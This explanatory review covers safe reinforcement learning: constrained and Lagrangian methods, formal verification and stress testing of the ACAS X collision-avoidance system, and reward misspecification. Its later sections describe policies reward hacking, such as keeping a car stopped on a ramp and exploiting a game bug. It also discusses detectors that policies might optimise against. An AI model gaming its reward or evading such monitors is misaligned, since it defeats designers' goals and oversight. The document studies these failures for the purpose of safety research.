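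The later paper *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that CAPS produced the least fluctuation in commands but restricted the policy too much. In two simulated tracking tests, CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, while a variant designed to reduce zigzagging commands scored −14.3 and −14.2. The variant's commands fluctuated as much as CAPS's in one test and about twice as much in the other.

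### Penalties and constraints

CAPS subtracts smoothness penalties at fixed weights, so a policy can still send violent commands if they earn enough reward. If a shortcut earns 12 points and the penalty for the damage is 10, the shortcut is worth taking. Doubling the penalty to 20 makes that shortcut a net loss, but one that earns 21 points would still be worth taking.

The weight is also hard to choose in advance. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy earned high reward but committed very many safety violations. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

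Seyde and colleagues found a similar result when they penalized large commands. On tasks where reward was rare, the ordinary policies reduced the penalty by barely moving, and their scores stayed at zero. The bang-bang policies could not reduce the penalty, so it did not discourage exploration, and they solved the same tasks.

A constraint sets a limit instead of a price. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer defines a cost separately from the reward and looks for the policy that solves

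maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

J_r is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. For a motor, the cost could be the charge drawn from the battery or the number of seconds above a safe temperature. The limit has the same units as the cost, so an engineer can take it from the motor's specifications. A penalty weight is an exchange rate between reward and damage, and no specification lists one. Achiam similarly argues that a designer cannot check before training whether a given weight will produce the required level of safety.

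### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to combine the reward and the cost in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The algorithm changes the weight λ during training. It first adjusts the policy to increase the expression while holding λ fixed. It then measures the new policy's cost, J_c, and adds K(J_c − d) to λ, where K sets how fast λ changes. If the result is negative, it sets λ to zero.

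Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.01 and the measured cost is 65. The algorithm raises λ by 0.4, and the next policy update gives more weight to reducing the cost. If the cost then drops to 15, the algorithm lowers λ by 0.1, which shifts some weight back toward reward.

At any given moment, the policy is subject to an ordinary penalty. But λ keeps rising as long as the cost stays above the limit, so a large reward can outweigh the penalty only temporarily.

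The temporary violations can be serious. In the circle task, the policy roughly satisfied the constraint until about the 350th round of training, when the robot learned to run. The violations then grew faster than λ could increase to correct them. Starting with a very high λ avoided such violations in two simpler tasks, but could greatly reduce the reward.

The cost also tends to oscillate. When it falls from 65 to 45, it is still above the limit of 25, so λ keeps rising. λ peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and by then it is large enough to push the cost well below 25. λ then falls until the cost climbs back above the limit, and the cycle repeats.

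Achiam points out that this rule works like a PID controller that responds only to the accumulated error, and he added the other two parts. In a difficult task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, responding to the present error damped the oscillations at all four cost limits he tried. Damping them would matter even more for a robot that learns on real hardware, where every violation during training can cause damage.

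### Results on Safety Gym and its successor

Safety Gym is a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning. It has 18 simulated environments with safety costs, in which one of three robots must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robots are a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot memorise a route.

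Achiam set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a policy that satisfies the constraint can still spend one step in forty touching a hazard. The table gives his results as fractions of those for PPO trained without a constraint. PPO and TRPO are common algorithms, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an earlier method that Achiam helped develop.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
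|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed at least about 97 per cent of the excess cost, but kept only a quarter to a third of the reward. Some loss is unsurprising, because the unconstrained policies earned part of their reward by going through hazards. But the loss was much greater for complicated robots. TRPO with the Lagrangian kept 57 per cent of the reward with the point robot, 37 per cent with the car and 5 per cent with Doggo. Doggo did learn to walk and reach its goals when trained with the same kind of algorithm without a constraint.

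These figures average three training runs per environment, and Achiam warns that his manual tuning may not show each method at its best. On a Doggo task, his PID version later reached combinations of high reward and low cost that the plain Lagrangian method could not.

CPO's failure is relevant to any constraint that relies on an estimate. In theory, CPO should come close to satisfying the constraint at every update, and it had done well in simpler tests. On Safety Gym, it broke the constraint in nearly every environment. To save computation, CPO limits an approximation of the expected cost. This approximation was another proxy, for the constraint instead of the reward, and Achiam's results indicated that it stayed within the limit while the real cost exceeded it.

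*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. It added new robots, tasks with several robots, and tasks in which the policy receives only camera images. One group of tasks gives more reward for moving faster but counts speed as a cost.

Ji and colleagues' cost functions for wheeled and legged robots cover speed, obstacles, dangerous areas, boundaries, fragile objects and moving objects. None of them measures motor heat or abrupt commands, so a policy could satisfy every constraint and still wear out a real robot's motors.

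For this reason, critics say that constrained learning merely moves the problem from writing a good reward to writing a good cost. Achiam accepts that a badly written cost can also produce unsafe behaviour, but replies that costs should be easier to reuse, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This argument is convincing for motors, since a safe temperature is the same in every task, but weaker for harms that depend on the task, which a designer has to identify each time.

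### Damage once in a hundred episodes

Even a well-chosen cost can hide rare accidents, because the constraint applies to an average. Suppose the limit d is 0.1 and a policy causes damage with a cost of 10 once in every 100 episodes. Its expected cost is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1

The policy satisfies the constraint exactly, as does a policy that causes slight wear, with a cost of 0.1, in every episode. The first might destroy a motor after a few days of use and the second might run for years, but they are equally acceptable under the constraint.

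Training may also give little warning of the accident. Each of Achiam's updates for the two simpler robots used a batch of 30 episodes. An accident that happens once in 100 episodes would be absent from about 74 per cent of such batches. Their measured cost would be zero, so the algorithm would lower λ. A batch with one accident would have an average cost of 0.33, and the algorithm would raise λ sharply.

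One answer is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches a certain level. If the designer allows a cost of 10 or more in at most one episode in 1,000, the policy above exceeds that limit by a factor of ten. But the constraint doesn't measure how far the cost exceeds the level, so an accident with a cost of 10,000 counts the same as one with a cost of 10.

Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 1 per cent. Here that average is 10, far above the limit of 0.1. It also rises with the severity of the accidents.

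A limit on the probability of damage and a limit on the average over the worst episodes both need much more data than a limit on the overall average. To be 95 per cent confident that damage occurs in fewer than one episode in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 episodes in a row without any. If damage occurs, the test has to be longer. An estimate based on the worst 1 per cent of episodes uses only one episode in a hundred, so 3,000 episodes provide 30 relevant results.

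A worst-case constraint requires the cost to stay within the limit in every possible episode. Test runs cannot establish this, so the engineer needs a model that bounds the possible disturbances, and the guarantee depends on those bounds being correct. If wind gusts have no upper bound, no policy can guarantee that a flying drone will stay within its tracking limit. A worst-case constraint can also greatly reduce reward, because the policy has to prepare for combinations of events that may never happen.

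A worst-case limit is more practical for something the controller sets directly, such as how much a motor command changes from one step to the next. Software can enforce this limit in any wind. The designer should include it during training, because adding it afterwards would change the system's response, as the filters did in Mysore and colleagues' tests.

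## Aircraft collision avoidance: an optimised policy under formal review

A worst-case limit requires a model of what can go wrong. Researchers studying aircraft collisions had such a model and used it to check a policy situation by situation. The policy's designers had optimised it for average performance.

The policy belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace an older system, TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, shortly before a possible collision, issue an advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

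ACAS X fits the argument so far less easily than the drones with overheating motors do, because its designers included safety in the score.

### A table of costs instead of a set of rules

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as a collection of hand-written rules. The system projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and chooses the mildest advisory that would keep them far enough apart. In simulations, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it. But unnecessary alerts became more common as traffic grew, and engineers could not easily predict the effects of changing a rule.

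The designers of ACAS X assigned penalties to events and had a computer find the policy. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Issuing an advisory carries a small penalty, as does strengthening an advisory or reversing it from climb to descend. These smaller penalties also serve safety indirectly, because pilots who receive too many alerts may stop trusting them.

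The computer also needs a model of how encounters develop. In the version for airliners, five numbers describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay.

Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest horizontally. For each situation one step earlier, it calculates the average penalty for every possible advisory over the situations that might follow, then repeats the calculation for the step before that. This produces a large table of expected penalties. In flight, the software interpolates between the nearest entries and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

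### What a low average cost can hide

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 2,000, staying silent has an expected penalty of 0.5. That is lower than the penalty for an advisory, so silence is the better choice even if an advisory would remove the risk completely. An optimal table therefore leaves some avoidable risk by design.

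The average can also hide a rare mistake, as it did with motor damage. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports the FAA's comparison of the two systems on simulated encounters.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a near collision, first set | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 |
| Probability of a near collision, second set | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 |
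| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

ACAS X did better on every measure. But suppose it always caused a near collision in a situation that arises once in ten million encounters. If every encounter in the first set counts equally, ACAS X had about 1,039 near collisions, and this fault would add an average of 0.6 to that total. Random variation between sets of this size is about 32, so nobody would notice the fault from the total.

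According to Katz and colleagues, the developers spent 15 months alternately testing the policy in simulation and adjusting it. More simulation of the same kind was therefore unlikely to be an independent check.

### Proving where an advisory is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the developers but built a separate model without probabilities. They asked whether an advisory would prevent a near collision on every path a complying pilot might fly.

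They began by assuming that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft also flies straight when seen from above but can change its vertical speed. They also assumed that after an advisory to climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at at least a quarter of gravitational acceleration until the aircraft reaches the required rate, and then climbs at that rate or faster.

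These assumptions determine the lowest path a complying pilot can fly. Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot responds immediately to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It reaches that rate after about 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is at least

25t − 39 feet

It is therefore 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder in level flight at the original altitude takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally, the advisory is safe. The safe region for an advisory is the set of all positions and speeds for which this kind of reasoning shows that the advisory is safe. For a climb, the intruder must at every future moment be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the lowest path.

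Delay shrinks the region considerably. Jeannin and colleagues assume the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction, at up to a third of gravity, before responding. With a 3-second delay, the aircraft in the example could sink more than 100 feet before starting to climb and might need 17 seconds to get 100 feet above its original altitude.

The next step was to prove that the regions are correct. Jeannin and colleagues wrote a hybrid model, which combines discrete decisions with equations for continuous motion, and used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits the theorem, which has roughly this form:

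(initial conditions and safe region) → [(keep the advisory or choose another safe one; accelerate; fly)*] no near collision

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the steps can repeat any number of times. If the encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory is safe, no near collision can occur in the model.

The definition of the region refers to every future moment, so it is slow to check directly. Jeannin and colleagues derived a set of inequalities that uses only the present positions and speeds, and proved it equivalent to the definition. Checking an advisory then takes only simple arithmetic.

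Finally, they compared the regions with the table by looking up the advisory at each grid point and testing it against the inequalities. If it failed, they tested the other available advisories and counted the point as a counterexample only if one of them was provably safe. If none was, they classed the point as unresolvable, since no policy can prevent a near collision between aircraft already too close to manoeuvre.

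### Billions of counterexamples

The group published three comparisons. The earliest, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), covered only head-on encounters. The latest, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), accounted for ACAS X's ability to correct an advisory later. In that comparison, a counterexample was a point where the advisory might leave no way for later advisories to guarantee safety, but a different first advisory would have left one.

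| Comparison | Points in the comparison | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12, head-on, immediate response | 4.46 million | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| Version 13, immediate response | 648.6 billion | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |
| Version 13, 3-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Version 13, later corrections allowed | 648.6 billion | 32 million to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) |

The range in the last row comes from 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. Allowing later corrections removed at least 94 per cent of the counterexamples, so in most of the 15 billion, ACAS X could wait and still recover.

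The percentages are shares of grid points, not of flights. The grid is finer where aircraft are close together, and it includes combinations of speed and position that rarely occur. The other 97.7 per cent of points in the 3-second comparison include the unresolvable ones, so they were not all safe.

In one counterexample, an advisory can cause the danger it is meant to prevent. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, the two would pass after about 22 seconds with roughly 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table's advisory is "Do Not Climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting altitude. The intruder descends to about 89 feet above that same starting altitude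 as they pass, leaving 67 feet of vertical separation.

Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was inaccurate horizontal timing in the table. To keep the calculation manageable, the designers had reduced all horizontal motion to estimates of the time remaining. The optimisation penalised near collisions heavily, but it relied on a model that sometimes predicted their timing incorrectly.

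Another case remained a counterexample even when the test allowed later corrections. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above is descending at 3,000 feet per minute. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to stay below the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have resolved the encounter.

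The developers began improving the timing estimates in response to the "Do Not Climb" case. Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers had also found a very similar case themselves through simulation. The researchers turned many counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, and it resolved many of them with later advisories. The developers tolerated some others because alerting earlier would have disturbed pilots too often.

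That last response is defensible, because a table that alerted whenever a worst-case pilot might get into trouble would produce more of the unnecessary alerts that made TCAS unpopular, and pilots might respond less reliably. The researchers had also made worst-case assumptions, so a counterexample was not always a real danger.

They discussed several ways to combine the safe regions with the optimised table. One was to add a very high penalty for advisories outside the regions. Another was to check each advisory in flight and replace it if it was unsafe, which would make safety a constraint instead of another penalty.

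### What the proof leaves outside

The theorem guarantees no near collision if the encounter satisfies the assumptions and every advisory respects its safe region. It does not cover encounters in which either aircraft turns, the intruder changes its vertical speed, or the sensors are wrong. It also excludes encounters with several intruders or with an intruder that has its own collision avoidance system.

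The comparison with the table also omitted the extra costs that ACAS X adds during flight, for example to avoid advising a descent near the ground. It covered only grid points, whereas real encounters usually fall between them. Interpolation can then select an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. Suppose climbing costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, descending costs 10 and 0, and levelling off costs 4 at both. Halfway between them, climbing and descending each cost 5, so ACAS X would advise levelling off, an advisory that checking the two points would not have tested.

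### A second learner that searches for near collisions

Lee and colleagues tested the software itself in a simulator, including the parts that the proof left out. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation draws encounters at random, so finding rare failures takes a very long time. They instead used adaptive stress testing, in which a second learner controls the random events and earns reward for making the system fail.

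In their tests, this learner controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. Its reward had these parts:

- a fixed bonus if the encounter ended in a near collision
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other
- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen manoeuvre.

The penalty guides the search towards closer encounters before it has found any failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in a near collision, the most likely one earns the highest total. Without the log-probability term, the learner could succeed by making pilots fly absurdly. The search does not need access to the inner workings of ACAS X. It chooses the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

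Lee and colleagues searched for near collisions and found them in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. They also compared their learner with Monte Carlo on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on the same laptop. The learner found more near collisions as the time increased, and Monte Carlo found none.

These are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble, and many of the sequences were extremely improbable. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just before passing it. The simulator overstated the likelihood of such manoeuvres because it left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. The second learner was also maximising a score based on an imperfect model, so people had to judge whether what it found mattered.

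In certain encounters with three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two about who should climb and who should descend. All three then received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The optimisation behind the table handles one intruder at a time, so it could not have prevented this. The developers already knew of the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

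Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the learner for making only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 with the opposite result. Several of the 28 involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to stop a fast climb. The penalty on alerts had therefore improved average performance partly by making these encounters less safe.

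ACAS X was still the safer system overall, and these results formed part of the case for certifying it. In September 2018, the standards body RTCA accepted it as the replacement for TCAS. A system can be safer on average and still do worse than its predecessor in some rare situations, and only a direct comparison of their failures would show where.

### Compressing the table into a neural network

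ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for drones, and it can advise horizontal turns. The table it uses to choose advisories is too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table from an early prototype. The approximation can introduce errors that the original table did not have. Developers test such networks on a finite set of inputs and expect them to behave well on the rest, as *DeepSafe* (2017) notes.

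*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to check a network over a continuous range of inputs. The engineer specifies a range and a forbidden output, and the program looks for an input in the range that produces that output. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody tested.

The network is hard to verify because many of its units compute max(0, x), which is zero when x is negative and x otherwise. With two cases per unit, a network with 100 such units has about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to check individually. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a unit's output differ from max(0, x), corrects these mismatches as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. For example, no split is needed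 if x is negative throughout the range being checked.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers used Reluplex and its successor to verify about 50 safety-related properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property is that the network gives no alert when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. The networks have since become a standard benchmark for verification programs, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites them as evidence that the technique could work on real systems.

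A property of this kind concerns a single decision, but a series of decisions that each look reasonable can end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop, where each advisory affects the next. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which starting points could lead to them. When this failed to prove safety, they made the cells smaller, until they found collisions that also occurred in the original, undivided system. The networks could satisfy many properties of individual decisions and still steer a drone into a collision.

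This result applies to networks trained on an early prototype. It is not evidence that the certified ACAS X, which uses a table, has the same fault.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) connected the two lines of work by checking networks for vertical advisories against safe regions like those of Jeannin and colleagues. If a network always chooses an advisory inside its region, the earlier theorem covers the whole encounter without simulating every series of decisions. The networks passed when the previous advisory was "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend". In other cases, the check found counterexamples. For instance, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, a network could advise an equally fast descent when that was unsafe.

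## Traffic, epidemic and insulin policies trained on flawed rewards

The reviewers of ACAS X could define exactly the failure they were looking for, which was two aircraft coming within the stated distances of each other. Traffic control and epidemic policy have no single event like this. They involve several conflicting goals that a reward has to combine.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when a reward function is slightly wrong. For each task they wrote a true reward and a flawed proxy, trained policies on the proxy alone, and scored them on both. They repeated this with weaker and stronger policies to measure how the damage changed with capability.

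### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving. They go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars and observes only those cars and their immediate neighbours. One road has an on-ramp where cars merge, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then one.

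The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. In the insulin simulator, every five minutes the policy chooses a dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on four hours of noisy glucose readings and past doses. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

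Some of the proxies give the wrong weight to something the designers value, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too little. Others use the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One has the wrong scope because it measures speed only near the merge. Similarly, a city that monitors only its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
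|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Charges too little for illness | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
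| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Concept | Yes | No |

### More capable policies, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In the harmful cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. With four of the proxies, the change was sudden, and Pan and colleagues call it a phase transition. Networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, but those above it learned a different strategy that sharply reduced the true reward. A developer who extrapolated from tests of several small networks would get little warning of the drop.

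Larger networks are not always more capable, so the researchers also varied three other aspects of capability. In Riverraid, they trained a policy for longer on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless, so a proxy can pass a test that varies one aspect of capability and still fail when another changes.

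The researchers let the traffic policy choose accelerations more precisely, and gave the epidemic policy better information by testing more of the population. The proxy reward stayed roughly the same in the traffic test and showed no clear trend in the epidemic test. The true reward fell in both, though only slightly in the epidemic test.

The researchers designed these flaws themselves, so finding five harmful proxies out of nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. A flawed reward can also work well. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some policies, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

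### The car that stopped on the ramp

The clearest abrupt change occurred on the road with the on-ramp, where the true reward was based on average commuting time and the proxy on average speed. Small networks merged the automated cars into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks kept the automated cars stopped on the ramp and never merged them. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for these cars, so the average speed rose, but the people in them were stuck.

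An invented example shows why a reward based on average speed can favour stopping one car. Suppose 20 cars all travel at 20 metres per second if one of them merges. If that car stops instead, the other 19 can travel at 25, which raises the average to 23.75.

| | Average speed (metres per second) | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 20 | 50 seconds |
| The car waits for an hour | 23.75 | 220 seconds |

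A stopped car's speed is zero however long it waits, so stopping one car in 20 lowers the average speed by at most a twentieth. The policy gains as soon as the other cars go about 5 per cent faster. But the average commuting time keeps growing for as long as the car is stuck.

The proxy counts the speed of drivers on the ramp as much as anyone else's, so this can happen without the designers overlooking those drivers. The designers chose a quantity that normally tracks commuting time, and the policy exploits a situation in which it doesn't.

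### Epidemic restrictions and insulin

The epidemic proxy counts illness and the severity of restrictions but omits their political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer its policy. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because imposing restrictions before the public can see signs of an outbreak may provoke unrest. This is a weaker example than the stopped car, since people could reasonably disagree about how much political cost should matter.

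With insulin, even the choice of the true reward is open to dispute. Pan and colleagues used a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar as the proxy, and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. A patient who struggles to afford insulin might object to that, but many others would gladly pay for the lower risk.

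*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles of health and cost. Its proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin, and its true reward measures the patient's health. A policy trained only on this proxy treated patients so poorly that its health score was about eight times worse than the starting policy's. The simulator supports both experiments, and its designers must decide whether health or cost is the objective before anyone can say which policy is hacking.

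### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A city usually can't look up the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could identify bad policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, meaning one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily excellent. They used small and medium-sized networks as the trusted policies.

The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares that policy's action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. It measures the difference using either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, then takes the mean or range of these distances over the run. If the result is high, it flags the policy as suspicious.

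One of the researchers labelled the policies as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to their true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. The table gives the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
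|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, speed replaces commute | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector fell below 60 on at least one task. The mean Jensen-Shannon distance did worse than guessing on the epidemic task, where the range of the Hellinger distance did best. Someone with a new task would not know which detector to use without bad policies to test the detectors on.

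Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of problematic policies it catches. These scores make the detectors look better than they are. In the first task, all three detectors had a best score of 0.824, which a detector could get by flagging all ten policies, because seven of them are problematic.

The detector's more basic weakness is that it measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful, so it could also flag an improvement. Pan and colleagues warn that if developers added the detector's result to the reward, the detector would have to withstand a policy optimising against it.

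### A proxy that works near a reference policy

Pan and colleagues considered whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward, and found that most were not. Proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated over the test runs, even where the true reward fell as capability rose. The correlation was lower after training than at the start, but still high. Of the cases they tested, only the merge task with speed in place of commuting time had a negative correlation.

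Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by such correlations. They start from a reference policy, which for traffic is a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero over the situations this policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

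The definition excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. It also sets a clear threshold at the reference policy's performance, because designers could have kept that policy instead of switching to a worse one. But the definition is narrower than the usual meaning of reward hacking. For example, the robot that cleans only the attic would not count if the reference robot cleaned nothing.

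By this definition, average speed is a good proxy on the merge road. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation under ordinary driving, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative one under their own policies. The two calculations are not strictly comparable, because one uses single moments and the other uses whole runs, but the contrast fits the explanation. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic gives a designer almost no data on how an average-speed reward scores that behavior.

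### How far the policy can safely move

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. If gains over the reference policy are in units of standard deviation under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Each combination of situation and action has a score, which is the new policy's share of time on it divided by the reference policy's share, minus 1. χ² is the average score over the new policy's behaviour, with later steps counting for less. It is zero if the two policies spend their time in the same way.

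The proof writes the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. Under the reference policy, the error has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average error only by changing how often it takes each action in each state, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits that increase to the square root in the formula. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

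Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy gains 0.9 on the proxy with a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 and χ² to 4, this lower bound falls to (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.125, so the designer can no longer be sure that the policy is better than the reference.

The bound holds only if the new policy sticks to behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, because the correlation doesn't cover anything else. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy is better on both rewards, but the guaranteed gain is not above zero for any policy.

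### Why actions alone are not enough

The bound suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The correlation r determines the weight of the penalty, and a weaker correlation requires a larger one. Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares the two policies' actions in each situation but ignores how often they reach that situation.

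The insulin task shows the problem with comparing actions alone. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each of the 288 decisions in a day. Each dose looks almost normal, but the effects accumulate and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels under the two policies reveals this immediately. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that nearly all penalties on actions alone fail to give a general guarantee about the true reward. For chatbots that give a single answer, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing the situations they lead to, because the answer doesn't affect later situations.

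Their choice of χ² also matters. The more common KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' shares of time, so it grows slowly when the new policy often does something the reference policy very rarely does. Suppose the new policy spends 10 per cent of its time stopped on the ramp and the reference policy spends 0.1 per cent. Then √χ² is about 3.1 and the KL divergence is 0.37. If the reference policy stopped there only 0.001 per cent of the time, √χ² would be about ten times larger, but the KL divergence would little more than double.

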